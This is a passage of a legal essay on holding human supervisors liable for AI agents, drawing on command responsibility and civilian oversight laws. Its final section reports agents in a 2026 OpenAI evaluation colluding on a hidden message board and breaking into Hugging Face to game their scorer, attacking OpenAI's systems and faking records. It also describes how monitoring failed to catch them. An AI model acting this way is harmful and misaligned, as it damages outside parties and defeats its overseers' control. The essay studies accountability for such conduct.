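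Robinson would restore the missing requirement by asking whether the superior's failure raised the risk of the crimes. A similar test would hold liable a supervisor who skips a check that works half the time. Robinson's test also limits liability for failing to punish. According to the argument in Opinio Juris' *MJIL Symposium* (2012), a commander who leaves past crimes unpunished is a party to later ones if the failure encouraged them, and is otherwise guilty only of dereliction.

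Robinson replies that criminal negligence is a gross failure of care, not a minor slip. A railway switch operator who plays cards and forgets an incoming train deserves punishment, even without wishing anyone harm. An accessory to a crime also need not share the intent of the person who commits it. The Rwanda tribunal held that an accomplice to genocide need not personally intend to destroy a group. Robinson finds Damaška's point about stigma slightly overstated, because convicting a commander as an accessory does not label the commander a murderer.

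Robinson's most original argument is that a commander who never asks what the troops are doing may show more contempt for civilians than one who monitors the troops, learns of a risk and hopes that nothing will happen. Knowing about a risk is usually more blameworthy than not knowing, but here that depends on why the commander does not know.

This is a good reason to punish a grossly careless commander, but a weaker reason to convict that commander of genocide. Lawyers care a great deal about the difference between an accessory and a perpetrator, but the public will mostly hear the name of the crime. Gray (2022), in *The Doctrine of Command Responsibility in Australian Military Law*, adds that accomplices must normally know they are helping, and that the Rome Statute covers accomplices and superiors in separate articles.

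Like the American argument at Rome about lethal force, Robinson's defence also depends on how dangerous armed forces are. Damaška's objection is therefore stronger for a supervisor in a credit department than for a general.

Meloni proposes a more graded approach. Superiors who know of a coming crime and deliberately let it happen resemble accomplices, and a court may convict them of the crime itself. Courts should be cautious about doing the same to superiors who were only negligent, and those who only failed to punish a past crime should answer for that failure alone. Meloni notes that some countries do hold people liable for negligence connected to another person's deliberate offence. The Italian criminal code, for instance, makes a newspaper's director liable for negligently failing to prevent crimes that others commit through the paper.

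### The Canadian and German offences

When countries wrote the Rome Statute into their own law, they chose different readings. The following table compares four of them.

| Country | What the superior is guilty of | Maximum punishment |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Aiding the subordinates' crime | The same as for that crime |
| Australia | Probably the subordinates' crime, since the law sets no separate penalty | The same as for that crime, up to life imprisonment |
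| Canada | A separate offence of breach of responsibility | Life imprisonment |
| Germany | The subordinates' crime, if the superior knowingly failed to prevent it | The same as for that crime |
| Germany | A separate offence of failing to supervise properly | Five years, or three if the failure was negligent |
| Germany | A separate offence of failing to report a crime | Five years |

Canada's law of 2000 was one of the first to make a superior's failure to supervise a separate offence. Robinson, who helped draft it, gives domestic legal reasons for the choice. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, as it is for the worst crimes, so treating the failure as a separate offence does not have to mean punishing it lightly.

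The German code of 2002 is closer to Meloni's approach, and Meloni calls it a good solution. A commander who knew that soldiers were about to shoot prisoners and let them do it faces the same punishment as the soldiers. One who could have discovered the plan but negligently failed to supervise the soldiers faces at most three years in prison. Robinson also commends the German model, although he considers command responsibility a mode of liability. He objects to a separate offence only when judges, rather than legislatures, create it.

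Neither country's current law would cover an AI agent. Both separate offences require a subordinate to have committed an international crime, so Spadaro's argument that a machine cannot commit one applies to them too. Lawmakers could borrow the German gradation, but they would have to replace the requirement of an international crime with something else.

### A separate offence for supervisors of AI agents

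The simplest statute would make it an offence for a supervisor to leave an agent unwatched, whether or not any harm followed. Suppose two supervisors both skip their daily sample checks for a week. One supervisor's agents behave perfectly, while the other's send fifty forged court notices. The statute would punish both supervisors equally because they were equally careless.

That is fair to the supervisors but would seem strange to the fifty debtors. It would also mean prosecuting people for harmless lapses, which would be excessive in an office where somebody misses a sample every month. But if the offence applied only when harm followed, the first supervisor would have no reason to change until the agents did something wrong.

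Traffic law offers a workable model. A driver who speeds on an empty road pays a fine, and one who kills someone by driving dangerously may go to prison. Similarly, a regulator could impose a small penalty for missing a required check, and a criminal court could deal with gross failures that lead to serious harm of the kind the check was meant to prevent. The penalty would then depend partly on the harm, as the Halilović judges proposed, without treating the supervisor as the person who caused all of it.

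A separate offence of failing to supervise would suit AI agents better than a mode of liability. It would not require a guilty agent or clerk, and the verdict would be more accurate, because a supervisor who failed to read the letters is not a forger. It would also largely avoid Damaška's objection, because the offence consists of the supervisor's own conduct.

Its main weakness is that it could let the worst supervisors off lightly. If the employee finds the forged notices on Saturday, sees that debtors are paying because of them, and decides to let the agents continue, a conviction for poor supervision would badly understate what the employee did. Germany avoids this problem by keeping the heavier liability for superiors who know, and a civilian law should likewise hold a supervisor who knowingly allows the harm responsible for it. This rule would need its own wording because there is no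 crime for the employee to aid.

Victims would also get less recognition that someone wronged them. Debtors would get that recognition from a forgery conviction, but a conviction for failing to check the agent's work sounds like a matter between the employee and a regulator. A court could reduce this problem by naming the harm in its verdict and ordering compensation. The offence would still have less of the moral weight that made command responsibility attractive as a model, and would look more like a workplace safety offence.

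### Sanctions without a criminal trial

Many failures of supervision do not deserve a criminal trial. In 2021, the American law professor James Kraska argued for a broader "command accountability" for weapons that use AI, which would also use administrative sanctions. An armed force can reprimand a commander or remove them from command without proving a war crime. Similarly, an employer could withdraw an employee's permission to run agents, and a regulator could ban a negligent manager from supervising them.

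Such sanctions are quick and suit the problem, because someone who cannot supervise agents should stop doing so. They also avoid most disputes about mens rea and causation. But they usually give the accused less protection than a criminal trial, and inside a company, the people deciding on the sanction may have caused the problem. For example, a director who refused to pay for a monitor could dismiss the clerk who missed the forgeries. An outside regulator would be a safer judge, at least when the supervisor could lose a career.

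### What experiments show about people in command

A rule that makes supervisors responsible works best if they also feel responsible. *Command responsibility in military AI contexts* (Oimann and Salatino, 2025) reviews psychological evidence on whether they do. Much of it concerns the "sense of agency", the feeling of causing one's own actions and their consequences. Researchers often measure it indirectly, by asking people to estimate the time between an action and its result. The interval seems shorter to people who moved themselves than to people whose bodies were moved for them.

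In a 2018 experiment by Caspar and colleagues, volunteers took turns as a commander, an agent and a victim. The commander told the agent to give the victim painful shocks. Agents felt less like the author of the shock when they followed orders than when they chose freely. Commanders also had a lower sense of agency when they gave orders than when they delivered the shocks themselves. Responsibility had therefore not simply moved from the person obeying to the person commanding.

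A 2021 study by the same group used a similar task and recorded brain activity with scans and electrodes. Areas linked to empathy were more active in people who chose to give a shock themselves than in people who chose to order one. Both had the same power to decide, so the difference suggests that distance from the act matters. Yet commanders rated their own responsibility higher when they gave orders to a robot than when they gave them to a person.

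These results may not conflict, since commanders could understand that nobody else can take the blame for what a robot does and still feel remote from the act. But the experiments are only indirect evidence about the employee in the credit department, because the commanders in the laboratory ordered the harm and knew it would follow within moments. Supervisors of AI agents usually order something lawful and learn of the harm days later, if at all. The experiments also did not test whether people who feel less agency supervise less carefully.

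To study how outsiders assign blame, Kneer and Christen gave Japanese, German and American participants Sparrow's example of an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime, and a version in which a human pilot commits it. Japanese participants held the commander equally responsible in both versions, while Germans and Americans blamed the commander more for sending the autonomous weapon. But in all three countries, participants blamed the commander who sent the autonomous weapon less than they blamed the human pilot in the other version. They were also quite willing to blame the weapon itself.

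Oimann and Salatino conclude that some of the pilot's responsibility does not pass to the commander. This assumes there is a fixed amount of blame to assign, which they acknowledge the philosophers Hindriks and Veluwenkamp reject. A pilot who deliberately kills civilians has done something worse than a commander who sent a weapon without foreseeing the crime, so it may be correct to blame the commander less.

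The willingness to blame machines is more worrying in practice. Oimann and Salatino warn that superiors might delegate tasks to machines to escape blame more easily, and cite other studies in which people monitoring AI received less blame than members of all-human teams. They rightly add that feelings do not settle who ought to be responsible. For example, a commander who feels no responsibility for a massacre may still be guilty of failing to prevent it.

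Lawmakers should rely more on specific duties than on a general sense of responsibility. A supervisor who has to read some of the letters and speak to debtors who complain sees the consequences more directly than one who sees only a daily total. Researchers could run tests in offices, with real agents and letters, to see whether this makes supervisors more careful.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

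Blame can also fall on a person who could do very little, whom the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame and protect the reputations of the system and its designers. The analysts who spent twenty seconds on each of Lavender's identifications are at some risk of this, as is a clerk who watches forty agents without permission to suspend them.

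An offence of failing to supervise could push more of the blame onto junior staff. Proving that a clerk missed an alert would be easier than proving that a director chose a system nobody could supervise. The log would show the clerk's name and the time of the mistake, while the director's decision might be spread over a year of meetings. Prosecutors with limited budgets would tend to bring the easier case.

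One reply is that accepting the role creates the duty. An officer who takes command agrees to watch over the troops and cannot later complain about having to answer for them. Oimann and Salatino mention a stronger version for military robots, a "blank check" under which people accept responsibility for whatever the machine does. This would close the responsibility gap by agreement, and those who agreed could at least demand rank, pay or better equipment in return.

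Consent can justify holding supervisors liable for the harm only if they could have refused the role and knew what it involved. A senior manager who asks to run a fleet of agents and earns a bonus from it meets that condition, but a clerk who is made a supervisor without warning does not. Consent also does not give the clerk any power over the agents that the clerk lacks. Even valid consent to answer for any harm is a poor basis for criminal punishment, because it would make people liable for harm that no amount of care could have prevented.

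An employee who accepts the role of supervisor can still take on a narrower duty to do what the role makes possible. Employees should be able to refuse the role without losing their jobs, and to give up the role if the employer withdraws the stop button, the alerts or the time to read them. An employer that appoints a supervisor without providing these would commit an offence of its own, and its directors might also be liable, as directors already are under some civilian laws.

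Even then, responsibility may stop near the bottom of an organisation. The Brereton inquiry, which Gray discusses, reported in 2020 on Australian special forces in Afghanistan. It found credible information that 25 current or former members of the armed forces had been involved in the unlawful killing of 39 people and the cruel treatment of two others. It placed responsibility overwhelmingly on patrol commanders, who were corporals and sergeants. The allegations concerned killings that these men or soldiers close to them had carried out, so they were not scapegoats.

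The officers above them had received standardised reports that often misdescribed events, and complaints from outside were presumed false. The inquiry called this "abandoned curiosity". Yet it found no evidence that officers from platoon level upwards knew of the crimes or were recklessly indifferent to them, and it did not find that these officers had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crimes. Even an offence of failing to supervise might therefore not have applied to them.

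A company could easily end up in the same position. If agents write their own progress reports and each manager forwards a shorter version, the directors will read that collections are up and complaints are few. A duty that applied only to the clerk would not change this arrangement. A better duty would require someone senior to check some of the reports against the letters the agents sent, and would hold that person responsible for failing to do so.

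## Civilian laws that already hold supervisors liable

Lawmakers who want to hold someone senior responsible for an AI agent can start from civilian law instead of the law of war crimes. American prosecutors have won convictions of company heads over contaminated food without proving that they knew of the contamination. A British regulator has fined a bank's technology chief for relying too heavily on a supplier's assurance that a new computer system was ready. Neither form of liability required a guilty subordinate, which is the element of command responsibility that fits AI agents worst.

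### Responsible corporate officers

In 1943, the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Joseph Dotterweich, the president of a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some of the drugs were adulterated or misbranded. The jury had convicted Dotterweich but not the company. The Court held, five to four, that Congress could put the risk on a person "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger", because customers largely cannot protect themselves against bad food and drugs. The majority declined to define which employees stand in that relation.

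Lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine. The U.S. Supreme Court made it more precise in 1975, in the case of Park, the president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. In April 1970, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had written to Park about unsanitary conditions in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971, FDA inspectors found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse. After another letter, Park asked the legal vice-president, who told him that the Baltimore manager was already dealing with the problem. In March 1972, inspectors found improvements, but also more food contaminated by rodents. Park testified that he left sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and did not think he could have done anything more constructive.

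The justices upheld Park's conviction. The prosecution had to show that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had not done so. It did not have to show that he knew of the violation, and his failure was itself "a sufficient causal link". An officer can raise the defense that he was "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation by producing some evidence of this, but the prosecution still has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power.

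The test does not require knowledge, but Park had received a warning. The prosecution used the 1970 letter to rebut his claim that he could safely rely on his staff, because mostly the same people were responsible for sanitation in both warehouses. A commander who had received a similar warning would probably have had reason to know.

It was enough that rodents had got at the food, and nobody had to prove that a warehouse worker had committed a crime. A statute on AI agents could similarly forbid a company to send forged court notices and hold responsible whoever had the authority to prevent it. A court would then not have to decide whether the agent was a subordinate or had a guilty mind.

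### The egg farmers who received prison sentences

Dotterweich and Park paid small fines. Dotterweich was fined $500 on each of three counts and received 60 days' probation, while Park was fined $50 on each of five counts. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit, an American appeals court, reviewed much harsher penalties against Jack DeCoster, the owner of an Iowa egg company, and his son Peter, its chief operating officer. The trial court had sentenced each of them to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

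From 2006, tests of the company's hens and barns found salmonella increasingly often. But before July 2010 the company tested its eggs for it only once, in 2009, and found none. Officials estimated that about 56,000 Americans fell ill in 2010 after eating contaminated eggs. Inspectors found rodents in the laying areas and manure piled to the rafters in one building. The DeCosters pleaded guilty. They said they had not known that the eggs were contaminated, but accepted that they had the authority to detect and stop the contamination.

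On appeal, they argued that the Constitution did not allow prison for an offence they had neither committed personally nor known about. Two of the three judges upheld the sentences, for partly different reasons. Judge Murphy wrote that the men were being punished for their own failure, and that Congress could create such an offence without requiring mens rea. Judge Gruender agreed only because they had been negligent, and read the Park decision as requiring negligence. Judge Beam dissented, finding almost nothing blameworthy in what they had done. The ruling is good authority for imprisoning an officer who was negligent, but much weaker if the officer took care.

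The Eighth Circuit relied on a finding that the DeCosters "knew or should have known" of the risks. Article 28(a) of the Rome Statute applies nearly the same words to military commanders. American delegates at Rome had wanted a more lenient standard for civilians, yet American law had long held grocers and drug wholesalers to a standard at least as strict as the one for commanders. Lighter punishment partly explains this strictness, since the DeCosters faced at most a year in prison for a misdemeanour, while a superior convicted of an international crime can face life.

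The doctrine also gives officers less reason to give up control. The justices in Park described a duty to seek out violations and, above all, to take measures to prevent them. If the head of a credit department launched agents that nobody could stop, the launch could breach a duty like this. The head could hardly claim to have been powerless, because he or she was free not to launch them. A clerk who never had permission to suspend the agents could claim this much more credibly.

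But the doctrine depends on a statute that forbids the result, and Congress wrote this one for food, drugs and similar products. Applying it to forged court notices would require a separate statute. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether such notices are dangerous enough to justify convicting a supervisor who didn't know about them. Such a conviction would be easier to justify if the agent controlled the dosage of a medicine.

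### Reasonable steps in British banking

Britain's Senior Managers Regime relies mainly on two regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The FCA supervises how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets, and the PRA supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. According to the Bank of England, the regime began in 2016 for banks, which must assign specified responsibilities, including compliance with the rules on outsourcing, to individual senior managers.

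Under Part V of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, *Performance of Regulated Activities*, a senior manager can be liable if the firm broke a rule in an activity the manager was responsible for, and the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach. *Action against approved persons senior managers*, a compliance manual, explains that the Financial Conduct Authority has to prove the steps were inadequate.

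Assigning responsibility in advance avoids some of the difficulty in the Čelebići case, where judges had to work out from the guards' behaviour whether Mucić was in charge. A bank's records show which manager was responsible for its computers on the day they failed, but not whether that manager had enough staff, information or power to do the job, so a regulator still has to examine what the manager could reasonably have done.

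### TSB's computer migration

In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its services from computers run by Lloyds, its former owner, to a new platform. SABIS, the technology arm of TSB's Spanish parent company, had built the platform with help from other suppliers. Customer data arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed for many people. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB took about eight months to resolve it fully.

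According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), SABIS wrote to TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, about two weeks before the move to say it was confident the platform would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, one of four important suppliers had not confirmed that it was ready, and most of the suppliers' confirmations mentioned outstanding tasks or tests. Abarca then assured the board in a single paragraph that it could rely on SABIS's confirmation, but did not attach the letter. He did not ask SABIS for an updated letter or check whether it had examined its suppliers' assurances critically. He also had not made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS, although some services had already moved to the new platform and had problems.

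The PRA concluded that Abarca had relied too heavily on a letter that partly expressed good intentions and expectations, and said that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities". It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless, and it acknowledged that he had been instrumental in postponing the move in 2017. It set the fine at £116,600, which was 15% of his relevant annual income of about £777,000, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled early. The PRA had already fined TSB £18.9 million, also after a discount.

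Abarca's position resembles that of someone who supervises an AI agent, because he was responsible for a system that other companies had built and that he could see only in part. Suppose a developer tells the credit department that a new model is ready for its agents and that the developer expects no trouble from the remaining tests. On the PRA's reasoning, the manager responsible should find out what those tests cover and see the results before the agents switch to the new model. If the agents had already forged a notice, the manager should also have the developer's work reassessed. The manager would not have to understand every part of the model.

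Abarca's case differs from the supervision of AI agents in two important ways. He had months to prepare for one large move, while a manager of AI agents may have to deal with frequent updates and new tasks. He also held a highly paid post whose responsibilities the bank had set out in writing, while an employee may be named supervisor at short notice, without comparable pay or written responsibilities.

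A bad outcome does not in itself prove that a manager acted unreasonably. In a case from before the current regime, described in Francis's *Gone to Pottage*, a tribunal cleared John Pottage, the former head of wealth management at UBS, because he had acted reasonably. Enforcement has also been rare. According to Stephenson Harwood's *First SMCR enforcement decision for failure to take "reasonable steps"* (2023), Abarca's fine was the first under the current regime for failing to take reasonable steps, seven years after the regime began. This could mean that managers were behaving well or that regulators found it hard to prove otherwise.

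### What the British duty means for AI agents

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, sets out what the regulator expects of companies that develop or deploy agentic AI in financial services. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the regulator's reminder that regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. A particular person at a British bank may therefore have to answer for an AI agent even without a new statute.

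It is less clear what that person must do. The FCA's Mills Review, published in July 2026, examined how AI affects retail finance. According to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), no respondent wanted to change the regime's model of accountability, and the review found that the model still worked well at lower levels of AI autonomy. But TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* reports that the opacity of more autonomous systems puts that model under strain, and CMS's *The Mills Review* describes what "reasonable steps" means for these systems as an open question.

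The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) followed in October with examples of good and poor practice. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complains that they do little to clarify what the regulator expects. The TSB case offers some guidance on suppliers, but none on how many tasks someone should check when an agent performs 10,000 a day.

*Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* repeats the UK government's aim of halving the regime's regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability "robust". Less paperwork need not weaken the duty, provided firms still record who is responsible for what.

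### Directors and officers in Delaware

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have developed a duty of oversight for directors. It is called the Caremark duty, after the health care company in a 1996 case. Directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention, or if they have such a system but consciously ignore it.

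In January 2023, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that corporate officers owe a duty of oversight, as directors do. An officer is normally responsible for only part of the company, such as its staff or finances, and must deal with warning signs there or report them to someone more senior. An officer in charge of a company's AI agents could owe the same duty, but a clerk who supervises the agents could not.

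Under Delaware law, unlike the Čelebići test, having no monitoring system can itself be a breach. But a claim succeeds only if the directors or officers acted in bad faith, and even a poor system usually defeats the claim. If a company reads ten of its agents' letters a month, its directors and officers might therefore avoid liability, although such a small sample would miss most forgeries.

Shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf, so any damages normally go to the company. A debtor who paid a forged demand would get nothing from the case. The duty exists to protect the company from its own managers, and it protects outsiders only when harming them also costs the company money.

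### The European Union's human overseers

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a supervisor for each system. A deployer of a "high-risk" AI system must assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer who gives an untrained clerk forty agents to oversee and no way to suspend them does not comply.

Reed and colleagues explain that the deployer must also follow the developer's instructions, maintain the quality of its input data, monitor the system and keep logs. They regard most of these as duties of care, but they regard the duty to suspend the system as absolute. That duty arises when the deployer has "reason to consider" that the system may present a risk. This resembles the international tribunals' "reason to know" standard, except that the deployer must act on a risk, before there is any crime.

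The EU AI Act does not make the overseer personally liable. The fines for breaking its oversight rules, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, fall on the deployer, which is usually an organisation. This protects junior staff from taking the blame, but a director who refused to pay for proper oversight may also escape any personal penalty.

Many office agents would fall outside the high-risk category. It includes systems that evaluate job applicants or people's creditworthiness, but probably not an agent that only sends reminders about unpaid invoices. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. Under the proposal, they would apply to uses such as hiring and credit scoring by 2 December 2027 at the latest.

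### Autonomy as an excuse

Some recent AI rules remove a defense without specifying which person is responsible. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it. The law does not require a company to name a supervisor.

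Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator replied that an organisation is responsible for the decision-making systems it uses. This principle makes the organisation accountable but does not identify the official who should have noticed what the system was doing.

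### How the laws compare

The table sets these laws beside the two paragraphs of Article 28. The entries for responsible corporate officers describe American food and drug law.

| Law | Who is liable | Control | Knowledge | Required measures | Sanction | Who must prove the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 28(a) | Military commanders | Effective control of the forces | Knew or should have known | All necessary and reasonable measures to prevent, repress or report crimes | Prison, up to life | Prosecutor, beyond reasonable doubt |
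| Article 28(b) | Civilian superiors | Effective control, with crimes connected to the superior's work | Knew or consciously disregarded clear information | The same | The same | The same |
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine | People with authority over the matter in a company | Authority to prevent or correct the violation | None required, though Gruender requires negligence | Find and correct violations, and set up measures to prevent them | Fine or up to a year in prison | Prosecutor, beyond reasonable doubt, but an officer who claims to be powerless must offer evidence |
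| Senior Managers Regime | Approved senior managers | Responsibility for managing the activity | No separate requirement | Steps reasonably expected of someone in that position | Fine, suspension or restrictions | Regulator |
| Delaware duty of oversight | Directors and officers | Their office, usually limited to an officer's own area | Bad faith, such as consciously ignoring warnings | Set up a reporting system and respond to warnings | Damages, normally paid to the company | Shareholders suing for the company |
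| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Use of the system under its authority | "Reason to consider" that there is a risk, for the duty to suspend | Competent overseers, monitoring, logs and suspension | Fine on the deployer | National authority |

### What command responsibility would add

Some of these laws are stricter on careless superiors than command responsibility would be. If a court applied Article 28(b)'s knowledge standard to Abarca, ignoring the requirement of an international crime, he would probably not be liable, because nobody found that he had consciously disregarded clear signs of failure. Park would have a good defence too, since he asked about the second letter and heard that someone was dealing with it. The DeCosters' case would be closer because they had seen years of positive tests from their barns but none from their eggs. All three cases would be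 much easier to prove under Article 28(a)'s standard.

The British duty also gives managers less reason to remain ignorant than Article 28(b) does, because a regulator applying the "reasonable steps" test can treat a lack of monitoring as a failure in itself.

Command responsibility would carry harsher penalties and, at least where it is a mode of liability, a harsher verdict. The PRA did not treat TSB's failures as Abarca's own, and it fined him about 10% of a year's income after the discount. An international court that treated him as a commander might have convicted him of his subordinates' crimes. Gray doubts that the doctrine fits easily into ordinary criminal law, partly because punishment there should be proportionate to a person's own fault. Most failures to supervise an office agent are much closer to Abarca's case than to a general's, and a fine based on income seems a better response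 to them.

The doctrine's main advantage is that it can apply to people who have power without the title. The British regime covers approved managers, and the Delaware duty covers directors and officers. A consultant outside both groups could still control a company's AI agents by setting their goals and holding the only password that stops them. The effective-control test would cover the consultant, as it covered Mucić even though he had no letter of appointment. American food law might also cover the consultant, but only if their position in the company gave them authority over the matter.

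The doctrine also applies in any industry. A British bank may have a senior manager who answers for its debt-collecting agents, while a furniture shop that uses the same agents has none. Lawmakers could require every company whose agents can cause serious harm to name a responsible manager, and apply the "reasonable steps" duty to that person. They could extend the duty to anyone who controls the agents in practice, so that a company could not avoid the rule by naming a manager with no power over them.

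## The doctrine applied to the July 2026 OpenAI agent incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody alleges an international crime, so command responsibility does not legally apply. But the incident is a real case for testing whether the doctrine could serve as a model for a civilian rule.

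Suppose such a rule replaced the underlying crime with a defined harm, an AI agent's unauthorised entry into another organisation's computers. That harm clearly occurred. The other elements concern people, and the public record contains little about what any particular employee knew or could have done, although it covers in detail what the agents did and which alerts reached OpenAI.

### The break-in

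OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and had relied on sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep the agents off the internet. No model had solved 198 of the tasks, and some of these were probably impossible.

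The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to have no contact with one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised inside an internal service. Roughly 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

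Between 11 and 13 July, the agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the agents also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions to the tasks. METR found that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. METR's explanation is more convincing because it is based on the agents' written reasoning, although METR had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. On either account, the agents pursued their assigned goal by a forbidden method, so Buchan and Tsagourias would not call them rogue.

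### Who would count as the superior

OpenAI was the developer and deployer, so no other company shared responsibility for supervising the agents. The possible superiors within OpenAI include whoever launched the runs, the staff on call for security alerts, whoever approved the restart on 7 July, and the leaders in charge of incident response. Neither OpenAI nor METR identifies the person who approved the restart. OpenAI now plans to "clarify decision rights" over pausing such work, which suggests these rights were unclear but does not show that nobody had them.

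Under the test discussed in "The effective-control test", a researcher who gave the agents their tasks and could end the runs would be a superior. Someone on call who could end the runs but had not set the tasks is a harder case. If their job included watching the agents, they had probably taken on part of the supervision. If their job was only to protect the network, they would be more like an administrator who can disable an account but does not direct its user.

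The agents also took instructions from one another. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of the 30 agents METR sampled at random had received work that originated with it. All of them had instructions to use only the specified flaw in each task. Two of the Bemba judges' four signs of missing control were present, because the agents disregarded orders and intermediaries stood between them and any human supervisor.

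### What that person could have stopped

Even so, OpenAI's staff could end the runs without the agents' cooperation. They did this on 19 July, when agents attacked OpenAI's own systems. An alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later.

As a rough estimate, a supervisor who responded as quickly as on 19 July could have prevented most of the Hugging Face intrusion. The agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July. If someone had received an alert at that point and responded with the same delay, the runs would have begun to stop at 10:12. By then, agents had already shared working Hugging Face credentials on the message board, but they did not run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers until 16:07.

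Many of the agents stopped at once early on 12 July, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators, and activity on the board then fell sharply. METR does not know why they stopped, but suspects that something outside the agents ended their runs. The drop in activity is further evidence that ending the runs worked, but not that anyone was responding to the attack, since OpenAI found the connection to Hugging Face only on 20 July.

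A person who could end the runs had effective control, though responders would need several hours to end them. If the researchers who launched the runs had to ask someone else to stop them, the researchers' control would depend on whether that person was available and likely to agree.

### The earlier signs

OpenAI's report lists several warnings before the restart on 7 July.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
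|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team observed an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access | The report describes no response |
| 27 June | After an alert, responders found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network | Staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that the same service had an administrator-level break-in | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the known flaws |

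Someone who knew all of this on 7 July had reason to know that the agents might attack an outside organisation, because the agents had reached the internet, broken into a system and worked together. The risk was less obvious to someone who knew only about the break-in discovered on 5 July, which concerned OpenAI's own service.

The record does not show that any one person knew everything. OpenAI states that on 5 and 6 July the existence of the message board and the importance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detection and response. It does not explain why this information had not reached them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that the monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation.

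This makes the test described in "The knowledge test" harder to apply, because a court has to ask what a particular superior knew or could have found out. Under the "reason to know" standard, a leader could have had enough information if he or she received reports containing the May observation and the June findings, even without reading them. If the May and June information stayed in another team's messages, the leader would have had only the July findings. A duty to seek information would cover more, since a leader who learned on 5 July that agents had taken over a service could reasonably have asked whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before.

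There were also public warnings. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies before the Hugging Face attack became public. These incidents showed that agents sometimes break rules. That is too general to warn of a particular attack, but it makes the findings of 27 June harder to dismiss as a harmless oddity.

### Measures and causation

Keeping the evaluation suspended after 6 July would have prevented this attack, because agents launched after the restart carried it out. But a reasonable superior may not have been required to do that. OpenAI had repaired the flaws it knew about, and the agents later got out through one that nobody had known about. The majority in the Bemba appeal allowed a commander to choose the less disruptive of two measures if it could reasonably be expected to work.

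Whether repairing the internal service was a sensible response depends on what the superior thought the problem was. Repair made sense if the service was faulty. But if the agents were looking for any way out, a repair would close only one route. The findings of 5 July fit the second explanation better, since agents that had taken over one service might well try another route. A superior who knew this could have restarted with a small group of agents and watched them before launching tens of thousands.

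Closer monitoring was another option. OpenAI says the system it now uses to read agents' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had already used such monitoring on internal coding agents. The agents also often stated openly what they were doing. METR found faked records of actions in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed, all of them small tests, but saw little interest among the agents in disguising their reasoning.

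Paging the security team does not by itself stop a run. On 27 June an alert reached people, but the run continued. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Monitoring combined with that rule would probably have prevented the attack, which meets the "high probability" test in "The duty to prevent, punish and report, and the question of causation". However, the estimate is OpenAI's own, and an attack is easier to detect when one already knows what it looked like.

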